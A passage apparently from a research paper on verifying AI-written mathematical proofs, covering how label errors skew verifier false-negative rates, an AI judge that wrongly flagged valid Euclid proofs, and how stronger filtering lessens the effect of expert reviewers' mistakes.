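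Five errors among 200 labels would have distorted the results. With the original labels, a perfect verifier would have appeared to reject five of 42 valid solutions, an FNR of 12%, so it would have failed the 5% limit. A verifier that made the same mistakes as the annotators could have passed.

Reviewers can also reject valid proofs, and so can AI judges that compare a proof with a reference solution. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts checked 29 errors that an AI judge had flagged in AI proofs of propositions from Euclid, and overturned three. The judge had compared those proofs with a longer one by Thomas Heath, Euclid's translator, and flagged them for leaving out an extra case that the statement didn't require.

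A better filter makes reviewers' mistakes less harmful. Suppose p = 0.05, the filters perform at their Putnam100 rates, and experts approve 90% of the valid proofs they read and 10% of the invalid ones. After filtering by vote, experts would read about 12 invalid proofs for every valid one, and only 42% of the proofs they approved would be valid. After filtering by the trained version of OSVerify, they would read about two invalid proofs for every valid one, and 81% of those they approved would be valid. An operator can estimate the experts' error rates by including some proofs of known validity among those they read.
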